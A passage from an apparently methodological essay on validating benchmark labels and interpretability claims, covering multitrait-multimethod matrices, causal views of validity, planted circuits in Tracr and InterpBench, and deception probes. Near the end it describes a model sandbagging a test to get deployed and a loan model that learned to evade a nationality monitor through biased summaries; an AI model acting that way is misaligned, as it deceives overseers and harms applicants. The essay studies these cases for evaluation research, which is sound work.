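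Freiesleben accepts that the two networks may differ but would still start with the human one, because people who read that a model "reasons" will understand the word in its human sense. Testing should also be easier than in psychology, because researchers can run the same model through hundreds of tasks but can rarely persuade the same people to sit that many tests.

Cronbach and Meehl expected new constructs to have few connections at first, and admitted that this leaves their meaning loose. It also makes failed predictions hard to interpret, because the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may not have checked the prediction properly. Researchers in a young field may be tempted to pick whichever explanation saves the label. If a deception probe fails on some examples, they can always decide that those weren't really deception. Cronbach and Meehl treat this as redefining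 the construct, and require new data to support the revised version.

Even so, a few predictions about deception follow from almost any definition. A model that repeats a common misconception is wrong without being deceptive, so a deception label shouldn't apply to it. The label also shouldn't apply to fiction, since a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't deceiving the reader. Tests like these can expose a bad label without much theory, but they do much less to confirm a good one, because a label that passes may still track some other property that nobody has thought to rule out.

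### Passing a checklist without testing the label

A second objection is that researchers can meet formal standards without learning whether their labels are right. Psychology offers some support for this. Kane quotes Robert Ebel's 1961 remark that validity is "universally praised, but the good works done in its name are remarkably few". Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the situation hasn't improved much, and that the validity of many popular measures remains unknown because few researchers quantify it with the networks that Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

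The verdicts in Mechanistic Validity show how this could happen with probes. A probe can reach the second-highest verdict, "Mechanistically supported", if it passes control tasks, if interventions along its direction work, and if other methods agree. A probe meant to detect deception might instead learn to detect role-playing if it was trained on instructions to pretend. It would still beat a probe trained on random labels, because the activations contain information about the role. Steering along its direction might well make the model lie more, by pushing it into a dishonest character. A second method that used the same labels could find a similar direction. The probe could therefore earn the verdict on genuine evidence, even though the claim that it detects deception would be wrong.

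Two of the framework's criteria, task specificity and confound control, could catch the mistake because they require researchers to consider related properties. In the case study, for example, a probe for the depth of a sentence's grammar may be measuring its length instead. But these criteria help only if someone thinks of role-playing as a rival explanation and builds examples that separate it from deception.

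Kane's approach makes this omission easier to spot, since anyone who writes out the chain has to defend the third claim separately. A good defence would include a prediction that could fail. Researchers could, for instance, predict that a deception probe will give low scores to openly fictional stories with dishonest narrators, then ask the model to write some. If the scores are high, the probe is picking up role-playing, whatever other evidence the researchers have for the label.

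## How a multitrait-multimethod test of labels works

Asking a model for stories with dishonest narrators would test a deception probe against one rival explanation. Psychologists have a more general test, which compares several constructs and several ways of measuring them. Campbell and Fiske set it out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), four years after Cronbach and Meehl's paper. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes it as partly an attempt to give researchers the practical procedure that the nomological network lacked.

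Campbell and Fiske start from the observation that every score depends on both a trait (their word for a construct) and the method used to measure it. The part that comes from the method is called method variance. In an early example, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. The two traits are unlikely to be that closely related, so raters who admired a teacher probably gave that teacher high marks for everything.

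A high correlation between two tests can come from similar traits or from a shared method, and nobody can separate these influences with only one trait or one method. Campbell and Fiske therefore measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations, which fall into four kinds, in one table.

| What the two measures share | Name | What the correlation reflects |
| --- | --- | --- |
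| Trait and method | Reliability | How repeatable the measure is |
| Trait only | Convergent validity | Whether different methods pick up the same thing |
| Method only | Heterotrait-monomethod | Any real link between the traits, plus method variance |
| Neither | Heterotrait-heteromethod | Any real link between the traits, plus anything the methods have in common |

The table has two kinds of blocks. A monomethod block covers a single method, with reliabilities on its diagonal and correlations between different traits below it. A heteromethod block compares two methods. Its diagonal, called the validity diagonal, contains the correlations between measures of the same trait, and the cells on either side contain the correlations between different traits.

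Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading the table:

1. Correlations on the validity diagonal should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of them should exceed the correlations between different traits across different methods in its own row and column.
3. Each should also exceed the correlations between different traits within the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

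The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the rest concern discriminant validity. Most of the published data that Campbell and Fiske examined failed at least one. In E. E. Anderson's 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel. That is about as high as the correlation between repeated wheel measurements of hunger (0.83) or thirst (0.92). Hunger measured on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box, so the measurement method accounted for much of what the wheel recorded.

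A single correlation can also mislead. In one study, interview measures of attitudes to one's father and to one's boss correlated at 0.64, which looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. But the interview measure of attitudes to the boss correlated at −0.10 with a checklist measure of the same attitude.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher labels the steps in a model's reasoning for backtracking and for reflection, once using a keyword list (K) and once using trained people (H). The table below uses invented correlations and leaves out the reliabilities.

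| | K: backtracking | K: reflection | H: backtracking | H: reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K: backtracking | – | | | |
| K: reflection | 0.60 | – | | |
| H: backtracking | 0.45 | 0.28 | – | |
| H: reflection | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | – |

The same-trait correlations, 0.45 and 0.40, are well above zero. They also exceed the correlations between different traits across methods, 0.30 and 0.28, so the labels meet the first two criteria. The fourth doesn't apply because two traits have only one relationship, which can't form a pattern.

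The human labels meet the third criterion, since 0.45 and 0.40 both exceed 0.35. The keyword labels don't, because the keyword labels for backtracking correlate more strongly with the keyword labels for reflection (0.60) than with the human labels for backtracking (0.45).

The extra correlation between backtracking and reflection appears only where both labels come from keywords, which points to method variance. If it came from a real link between the traits, it should also appear in the human labels and across methods. But when people labelled the same steps, the correlation was only 0.35, and the cross-method correlations are lower still.

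Campbell and Fiske estimate this effect by subtracting the cross-method correlation from the within-method correlation. The two cross-method correlations average 0.29, so the estimate is 0.31 for the keywords and 0.06 for the people.

The likely cause is that the two word lists overlap. If "wait" appears on both, every step containing it gets both labels. Campbell and Fiske noticed the same problem in a personality inventory that scored the same item on several scales, and recommended scoring each item on only one. Here that would mean putting each word on only one list.

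People label less consistently than a keyword list does, which lowers every correlation that involves human labels. Campbell and Fiske warn that low reliability in one measure can exaggerate the apparent method variance in another. The standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If two people's backtracking labels correlated at 0.56, and the keyword list's reliability is 1, the corrected convergent correlation would be 0.45/√0.56, or about 0.60, and the keywords would no longer fail for backtracking.

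That figure is plausible, since McKenzie and colleagues' raters reached a kappa of about 0.55, and kappa equals the correlation for yes-or-no labels with equal base rates. But correcting the correlations between different traits measured by different methods raises their average only to about 0.39, well below 0.60. Noisy human labels could explain the failed criterion, but probably not all of the method variance.

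### Why two binary labels may be unable to agree

Yes-or-no labels raise another difficulty, because two of them can correlate perfectly only if they have the same base rate. Let one label mark a share p of the examples and the other a larger share q. Their correlation is

r = (share that both mark − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

The share that both mark can't exceed p. Putting p in its place and simplifying gives the ceiling:

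maximum r = √(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))).

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, this ceiling is √(0.07/0.27), or about 0.51. Kappa also has a ceiling, which is 0.41 at these base rates.

Suppose the keywords mark 10% of steps for each trait and people mark 30%. No correlation between a keyword label and a human label could exceed 0.51, while the two keyword labels could correlate up to 1. The correlation of 0.60 between the keyword labels would exceed every possible convergent correlation, so they would fail the third criterion even if each list picked out only genuine cases.

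Such a gap in base rates can arise when two methods measure the same thing with different thresholds. The keywords might catch only the most explicit backtracking, while people also count hesitant cases. The researcher can check by counting the steps that both methods mark. Suppose that, out of 1,000 steps, the keywords mark 100 and people mark 300. A correlation of 0.45 then means that people also mark about 92 of the keywords' 100, which suggests that the keyword method has a stricter threshold. If each method marks 300 steps, the same correlation means that they share only about 185, which suggests real disagreement about which steps count.

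In the keyword audit by Yan and colleagues, the keywords marked about 16% of steps and the judge marked about 17%. With base rates this close, the ceiling on their agreement was about 0.95, so unequal base rates explain very little of their disagreement.

If a method gives graded scores, the researcher can choose cut-offs that equalise the base rates. Another option is the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each label as a cut-off on a continuous scale and estimates the correlation between the underlying scores. It assumes that these scores are normally distributed, which is hard to verify for a label like backtracking.

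### A word-list tool against a language model

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) built a matrix from 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users. They scored each post by two methods on 26 psychological scales, including neuroticism, security and appetite for gambling. The first method extracted features with SEANCE, a tool that matches text against lists of words with known emotional and social associations. The second used GPT-4o to identify psychological patterns and quote the evidence for them. In both methods, GPT-4o then answered standard questionnaires as if it were the post's author, using only the extracted features.

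The two methods' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.06, ranging from 0.01 to 0.12. Correlations between different traits were similarly low. But Harry and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.71 between the two 26-score profiles of each post. They conclude that the methods capture the same constructs but differ in calibration.

Differences in calibration are a poor explanation for the correlation of 0.06, because a correlation doesn't change if one method adds a point to every score or doubles the spread. If the two methods ranked the posts alike on neuroticism but used different parts of the scale, the correlation would still be high. At 0.06, the scores share less than half a percent of their variance. The word-list scores were often bunched together, which can lower a correlation, but such scores also do little to distinguish one post from another.

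The profile correlation of 0.71 is hard to interpret because it compares 26 scales within one post, and scores on some scales are high for nearly everyone while scores on others are low. For example, most people value kindness more than they approve of unethical risks, so two profiles can look alike even if they describe different people. Harry and colleagues standardise the scores before merging the two routes, which would remove these differences between scales, but their formula for profile agreement appears to use the raw scores.

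Harry and colleagues illustrate six psychological types with profiles of real users. Two of these users, a warm, sociable helper and a withdrawn, anxious person, have scores that correlate at about 0.86 on the 13 scales for personality, motivation and risk that appear in both profiles. This is one hand-picked pair and only half the scales, but it suggests that a post's word-list and GPT-4o profiles could correlate at 0.71 without agreeing on anything specific to that post. The paper doesn't report a proper baseline, which would compare each post's word-list profile with the GPT-4o profile of a random other post.

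The low correlations between different traits don't help much either. Harry and colleagues take them as a sign that neither method confuses one construct with another, but random numbers would also produce low correlations. Discriminant validity requires the same-trait correlations to be clearly higher than the rest, and here hardly any are. The published matrix only compares scales across the two methods, so readers can't check the third criterion.

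The study's comparisons between groups provide some better evidence. Harry and colleagues predicted five differences, such as higher neuroticism in posts from a forum about suicide and greater concern for security in a forum about personal finance. Both routes gave the expected direction for all five. Averaging over many posts can reveal a weak signal that barely shows in individual scores, so the word lists probably contain a little relevant information. That may be enough to compare forums, but it wouldn't justify using either score to label a single post. The routes also weren't fully independent, because GPT-4o filled in the questionnaires for both, and this should have made agreement easier.

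### Five judging protocols for the same symptoms

The second matrix looks much better. *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations used to assess depression. Its construct is whether a transcript contains enough evidence to assess a symptom such as poor sleep, not whether the person has it. In an early version, five LLM judging protocols assessed nine symptoms in 587 transcripts.

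Judgments of the same symptom under different protocols had an average correlation of 0.738, compared with 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. On average, then, the judgments depended much more on the symptom than on the protocol.

Some transcripts contain more information about every symptom, which raises all the correlations. Xu and colleagues adjusted for this by subtracting each participant's average score. The correlations then fell to 0.620 for the same symptom and −0.069 for different symptoms. Subtracting an average forces some scores below zero whenever others are above it, and with nine unrelated symptoms of equal variance this alone would produce a correlation of −0.125. The negative value therefore doesn't mean that evidence about one symptom crowds out evidence about another.

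On average, these figures easily satisfy the third criterion, but Xu and colleagues say the figures don't independently confirm construct validity. One reason for caution is that all five protocols relied on language models.

### When two methods count as one

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum. Reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Agreement between two LLM judges that read the same text under the same instructions seems closer to reliability, even if different companies trained the judges.

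The matrix can detect method variance that spreads across traits, as with overlapping word lists, but it can miss errors that are specific to one trait and common to all the methods. Suppose every judge treats any mention of sleep as evidence about the patient's sleep, including "My mother can't sleep at all". Their labels for sleep will agree, which raises the same-trait correlations. Correlations between different symptoms won't rise, because each symptom has its own vocabulary. The shared mistake will therefore look like both convergent and discriminant validity.

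Xu and colleagues found signs that LLM judges share weaknesses. A newer panel of three models, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, produced a respectable matrix, with values of 0.514 for the same symptom and 0.235 for different symptoms. The researchers then edited transcripts to make the correct verdict known, for example by having the patient retract an earlier statement. Across six kinds of edit, people recovered the intended verdict in 80% to 92% of cases, while individual judges did so in 4% to 28%. Technical faults caused some of the failures in the first run, but the judges still fell well short after the faults were fixed. They did better on ordinary transcripts, where the reference built from their combined labels matched the human consensus in 76.5% of 120 cases.

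High agreement doesn't prove that judges share errors, however. Xu and colleagues calculated a statistic that makes their five original protocols seem equivalent to 1.4 independent raters, but they explain in an appendix why this reading is too pessimistic. If five raters independently answer a balanced set of yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 5% of the time, their answers correlate at 0.81 because they are nearly always right, and the same statistic comes out at 1.38. A researcher needs some cases with known answers to find out whether judges share errors.

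Measures that look different can also correlate partly because they all come from language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' questionnaire answers about themselves with ratings of their behaviour. For responsiveness (roughly, adapting to the user and engaging with the request), the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by LLM judges but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for length and formatting. The evidence is thin because it covers only 25 models, the difference between the two correlations has a p-value of 0.04, and the other four traits show no comparable pattern. Still, a researcher who checked the self-reports only against LLM judges would have been too confident in them.

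*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) tested convergent validity by giving models two personality questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items. The questionnaires come from different research traditions, which makes them somewhat independent. But each model answered both by rating statements about itself, under the same set of invented biographies, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard the two questionnaires are arguably a single method.

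Human raters can lose their independence too. In one of Campbell and Fiske's main examples, trainee psychologists rated themselves and their teammates, and staff rated the trainees after seeing those ratings. For assertiveness, staff and teammates agreed at 0.71, while teammates' ratings and self-ratings agreed at 0.46. Campbell and Fiske give most weight to the lower figure because it comes from separate methods. Annotators who see an LLM judge's label before choosing their own create the same problem.

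### Disagreement over how to estimate the effects

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye. They thought summary statistics were unnecessary at that stage, because they meant the matrix to show researchers which measures to improve. Later psychologists objected that observed correlations mix real relationships with measurement error, and that their criteria included no significance tests.

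Many turned to factor models, which estimate the influences directly. In the best-known version, each score is a weighted sum of a trait factor, a method factor and random error:

score = a × trait + b × method + error.

The model allows traits to correlate with other traits, and methods with other methods. It matches Campbell and Fiske's reasoning closely, but it needs a lot of data. A matrix with two traits and two methods has six correlations, but the model has ten unknowns (eight weights, one correlation between traits and one between methods), so there is no unique solution. With three traits and three methods, there are 36 correlations for 24 unknowns.

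Estimation can still fail with larger matrices. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the model often fails to reach a solution or produces impossible results such as negative variances, even on simulated data built to fit it. Simpler versions, which assume that methods are uncorrelated or leave out one method factor, have fewer of these problems but restrict the form method effects can take. Specialists disagree about which version to use.

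Marsh and colleagues revise the original comparisons in three ways. They measure each combination of trait and method with several items where possible, so that they can estimate correlations without random error. They turn the criteria into statistical tests. They also treat traits and methods symmetrically, because the methods are often interesting too.

One example uses data from 18,047 school pupils on five traits, including self-concept and achievement, with mathematics and four sciences in place of methods. Correlations between measures of the same trait in different subjects averaged 0.43. This was 0.28 higher than the average correlation between different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than that between different traits in the same subject, and for mathematics the smaller gap disappeared. For example, a pupil's enjoyment of physics was about as strongly related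 to other attitudes to physics as to enjoyment of other subjects. It would be a mistake here to call the school subject a "method" and treat its influence as error.

Whether the variance that labels share counts as method or trait can depend on the research question. Someone studying backtracking and reflection would treat whatever the keyword lists for those behaviours have in common as method variance, but a researcher interested in how models express hesitation might treat it as the trait.

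For most benchmarks, direct comparison with a correction for unreliability seems the better choice, because few researchers will have enough traits and methods for a factor model, and the criteria are easier to check. Researchers can still use several items, as Marsh and colleagues do, by splitting a keyword list in half or having several people label each example.

### Building a matrix for a benchmark

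A benchmark builder could apply all this as follows.

1. Choose at least three constructs: the target, a close neighbour that the labels might confuse with it, and something that should be unrelated. For backtracking, these could be backtracking, reflection and whether a step contains arithmetic. Write down the expected correlations before labelling anything.
2. Choose at least two methods that are likely to make different mistakes. A keyword list and trained people who read the whole transcript would do. Another possibility is to alter a step and see whether the model's answer changes. Several LLM judges with the same instructions should count as one method until they have passed tests with known answers.
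3. Label the same random sample for every construct by every method, one construct at a time. In data that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, observers who rated popularity and expansiveness in the same task produced correlations of 0.84 and 0.73 between them. When the ratings came from separate tasks, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.32.
4. Have more than one person label part of the sample, to estimate reliability. For an LLM judge, reword the instructions and run it again.
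5. Compare the base rates and calculate the ceiling for each pair of labels. If a ceiling is low, adjust the cut-offs or count how the labels overlap before drawing conclusions.
6. Calculate the matrix and the uncertainty of the gaps that matter. Steps from one transcript tend to resemble one another, so resample whole transcripts instead of single steps.

The test needs a fairly large sample. In the invented example, the gap between 0.60 and 0.45 would have a standard error of roughly 0.10 with 100 independent examples and 0.05 with 500. Most of the human checks described earlier would be too small to establish that gap.

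If two methods fail to converge, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations. Both methods may be inadequate, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. The third explanation is a serious possibility for reasoning behaviours. If it is correct, a better keyword list won't help, and the researcher needs the separate labels that Bean and colleagues recommend.

Campbell and Fiske accept agreement between two clearly different methods as the minimum for convergent validity, but point out that nobody can show that a measure is distinct from every other trait. Even a matrix with good results can help rule out role-playing as an explanation for a deception label only if role-playing is one of its traits.

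## The view that the property must cause the label

A multitrait-multimethod matrix contains only correlations, so it can't show why a label and a property are correlated. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Under this definition, validity is a fact about the test rather than a judgement about the evidence, so a label could be valid before anyone had checked it, or invalid despite a good deal of supporting evidence.

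Suppose a researcher prompts a model to give 100 lies and 100 honest answers, and the prompt for lies also tells the model to sound confident. The word "certainly" appears in every lie and in no honest answer. A rule that labels answers containing "certainly" as lies correlates perfectly with lying. In this dataset, the label and lying also have the same correlations with every other variable, so no pattern of correlations could show that the rule is invalid. But the prompt causes both the lies and the word, and lying has no effect on the label. If the researcher removed the request to sound confident, the model could keep lying while the rule labelled every answer honest.

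A surface cue can be a good basis for a label if the property causes the cue. A mercury thermometer shows only the height of its mercury column, but it measures temperature because temperature changes that height. Similarly, if lying itself made the model write "certainly", a rule that labels answers containing "certainly" as lies would be valid on this view for as long as that link held.

### Separating the property from the cue

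The table shows four possible rules for assigning a positive label, depending on whether a property and a cue are present.

| Property | Cue | Follows property | Follows cue | Needs both | Needs either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | Present | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absent | Absent | No | No | No | No |
| Present | Absent | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Absent | Present | No | Yes | No | Yes |

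The rules differ only when either the property or the cue is present without the other. The causal view therefore requires a benchmark builder to change each one while holding the other fixed, and see which change affects the label. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point about concepts inside a network in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can recover them separately.

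The ROUGE-L rule for hallucinations, for example, labels an answer "correct" only if it is both true and brief. When the reference answer is "Paris", the rule accepts "Paris" but rejects the longer true answer "The capital of France is Paris". It also rejects both "Rome" and "The capital of France is Rome".

Among short answers, an answer's truth affects its label, so ROUGE-L arguably satisfies Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity. That definition is too weak for a benchmark, where the label must also stay the same when only the answer's length changes.

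Holding the cue fixed is the wrong test when the property acts through the cue. Clamping the mercury in place would stop a thermometer from responding to heat, but it wouldn't show that thermometers are invalid. Before running the test, the researcher has to decide whether the cue is produced by the property or separately by the prompt.

A more basic problem with condition labels is that the model's behaviour can't affect them, because the prompt determines the label before the model produces anything. Strictly speaking, a condition label records only what the researcher did to the model and doesn't measure deception. It can still be accurate if the prompt reliably produces deception, but the researcher needs separate evidence that it does.

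### Compiling a program into a network

When researchers plant the ground truth, the labels also come from what the researchers did, but the link between the design and the property is much more dependable. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble those of transformer layers.

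One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", an intermediate variable called is_x takes the values 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, in which the tokens lead to is_x and is_x leads to the output.
2. It works out which values each variable could take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite.
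3. It translates each operation into a network component. Operations on a single position become multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), and operations that combine positions become attention heads, which move information between positions.
4. It assigns the components to layers, placing each one after those it depends on.
5. It joins them into one model and gives every variable its own directions in the activations.
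6. It converts the result into weight matrices.

The compiled network has 14 activation dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the fraction. A researcher therefore knows where each variable is and which layer computes it, and can check an interpretability method's answer. For example, a probe could read is_x perfectly from the input, because one input dimension already records whether the token is "x". But the network doesn't compute is_x until the first MLP, so it would be wrong to conclude from the probe that it had already done so.

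Compiled networks differ from trained ones, however. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into shared dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by training a projection that compressed the activations into fewer dimensions.

A compressed sorting network remained almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point the same way. It had apparently begun to store each token's target position as a single number instead of giving every possible position its own dimension. The program's labels therefore no longer described the network exactly.

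### Training a network to follow a program

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new transformers to follow the causal structure of known programs. The benchmark contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs.

The training relies on interchange interventions, in which the researcher runs a network on one input but replaces one component's activations with those from another input. For example, the fraction program's final output is 1/4 for "xaca" and 1/2 for "xxca". If the program processes "xaca" with the is_x values from "xxca", its final output becomes 1/2. The same swap in the network's matching component should have the same effect.

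Training penalises the network in three situations:

- The network gives the wrong output without any intervention.
- A swap in a matched component has a different effect from the corresponding swap in the program.
- A swap in a component that matches nothing in the program changes the output.

Gupta and colleagues added the third penalty because networks trained with only the other two did part of the computation in components outside the intended circuit. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs.

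This is good reason to think that the matched components do what the program specifies and that the others don't affect the answer, at least for inputs like those in training and for swaps of activations between them. But when Gupta and colleagues set components to zero, some outside the circuit did affect the output. They concede that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The training also matches whole attention heads and MLPs, so it doesn't determine how a component encodes a variable internally.

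Known circuits can settle comparisons that hand-made labels leave open. An earlier study, which relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand, found little difference between two circuit-finding methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing. But on the 16 main InterpBench models, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time.

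### Are planted mechanisms like learned ones?

The main objection to planted ground truth is that forcing a network to use a known mechanism may make it unlike networks that learn their own. But if researchers let the network learn freely, they can't be sure what it learned. Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that InterpBench networks are realistic. In the example they show, the weights of a trained InterpBench network are distributed similarly to those of an ordinary network. Across a sample of tasks, ACDC's behavior on ordinary networks is also closer to its behavior on InterpBench networks than to its behavior on Tracr networks.

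But some of ACDC's advantage over subnetwork probing may come from how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to 100% agreement. Gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Subnetwork probing relies on them, while ACDC intervenes on the network directly. Another method that uses gradients did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients don't put every such method at a disadvantage.

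The networks are also very small, and each performs a single task. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar. Gupta and colleagues go further and say that methods which fail on InterpBench won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. That claim seems too strong, since a method could fail because of some peculiarity of planted networks. Gupta and colleagues left out SAEs because such small models contain too few features for a meaningful test.

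A larger obstacle for labels such as "deceptive" is that nobody knows how to write deception as a RASP program. Researchers can train a model to lie or hide a goal, but the training doesn't specify the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

### What causal claims assume

In ordinary networks, causal claims depend on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests:

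- **Association:** Certain activations predict refusal. This shows only that refusal is decodable.
- **Intervention:** Replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows an effect under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism.
- **Counterfactual:** On a particular prompt where the model complied, a certain change to the activations would have made it refuse. This needs further assumptions about what stays the same.

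Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the next. Refusal is a relatively easy case because a reader can usually see whether a model refused. For deception, a researcher who intervened would observe only a change in the label.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That figure depends on how they placed common verbs on the ladder. They treated "encodes" as open to a counterfactual reading, so a claim that used the word to mean only "is decodable" would still count towards the total. They therefore call these mismatches potential gaps, which seems right.

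Lin and Liu (2026) make a related complaint in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They object when researchers offer a good score in place of identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support a causal conclusion. For example, if swapping some activations changes a model's output, a researcher may assume that the swap didn't work by switching on a dormant pathway.

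One person coded ten papers from four areas of interpretability, including SAEs and probing. Eight of the abstracts made implicit causal claims, and the other two made explicit ones without naming a basis for them.

| Question about the paper | Yes | Partly | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it state its identification assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a test that could falsify them? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
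| Does it use a validation score in place of the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

For the first question, "yes" required a dedicated section. Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. But these coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, so this result is very weak evidence about the full papers. The coders judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders' agreement (kappa) was 0.43 on that question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The audit is better evidence that such papers exist across several areas than of how common they are.

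Lin and Liu propose that researchers say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if an assumption failed. This proposal doesn't depend on the counts. Like Kane's interpretive argument, it would require anyone using a deception probe to defend the probe's labels openly.

Some researchers reply that none of this matters if a method works. Joshi and colleagues attribute this pragmatic view to Neel Nanda and others. It holds that researchers should choose practical test tasks and judge methods by their success on them. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. This is a good reply when a probe has to work in untested conditions, but it has less force when a method will be used on the same kind of data it was tested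 on.

### Interventions that change more than one thing

Even a direct intervention may not isolate one cause. Researchers often check a proposed circuit by replacing the signals outside it and measuring faithfulness, which is how closely the output still matches the intact model's. The replacement removes the outside signals, but it also gives the remaining components inputs they wouldn't normally receive. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion.

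Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits on ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks in ordinary language models. They called a circuit better if it matched the intact model's answers more often on new prompts. On the four ordinary tasks, they also compared circuits from four discovery methods. The worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

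Some disagreement is unavoidable, because the faithfulness measure compared whole probability distributions, and a small change in probabilities can flip an answer. But the type of intervention also mattered. For one set of circuits that Geng and colleagues had made by editing a known one, choosing by faithfulness gave the wrong result in 4.4% of pairs when replacement signals came from other prompts and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent errors for a further test, and restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of them. Because these cases were selected, the result shows that context distortion can cause such errors but not how often it does.

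Changing a property through a prompt has similar side effects, such as the role-playing that comes with an instruction to deceive. Steering has the same problem because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, one direction may combine several concepts.

Beliefs are especially hard to change in isolation. A researcher can replace "Paris" with "Rome" and know that the word has changed. But suppose the researcher wants "The meeting is at three" to be honest in one example and a lie in another. The model must believe the same sentence in the first example and disbelieve it in the second. Adding a note that the meeting has moved to four changes the model's evidence, but the model may overlook or distrust the note. The researcher could ask the model separately when the meeting is, though a model willing to lie about the time might lie again.

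## The view that some properties cannot yet be labelled

Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. They worry, for instance, about a model that deliberately does badly on a test because it reasons that a poor result will get it deployed. If existing datasets contain nothing comparable, a detector's high score on them is weak evidence that it would catch such a model. Smith and colleagues still expect that strategic deception can in principle be identified in AI systems, as it can in some animals.

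### Reflex or strategy

Smith and colleagues want a detector for deception that depends on what the deceiver expects someone else to believe, as a poker player's bluff does. Misleading others doesn't always require such an expectation. A stick insect misleads predators with the shape of its body and can't stop doing so. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. Its owner has formed a false belief, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door.

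One observation isn't enough to tell whether behaviour is habitual, like the dog's, or strategic, like the poker player's. If the dog keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, that suggests a habit, whereas a poker player would change tactics. Labelling behaviour "strategic" is therefore a claim about what would happen in situations the transcript doesn't contain.

The same doubt arises with a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The model summarises each application, and a second copy of it reads the summary and makes the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about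 some nationalities. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but they think only a separate investigation could tell. If it was a reflex, a benchmark that labelled these summaries "deceptive" would penalise a detector that correctly responded only to plans.

### Role-play or intent

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending that someone accept it as true. Each of its 1,500 examples includes a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to say something false, and neutral questions about the same fact. The model answers a neutral question three times, plus two indirect questions if the fact is yes-or-no, and consistent answers count as its belief. An LLM judge identifies what each response asserts, and a program compares the assertion under pressure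 with the belief. On 150 examples, the automatic labels matched labels based on manual judgements 86.4% of the time.

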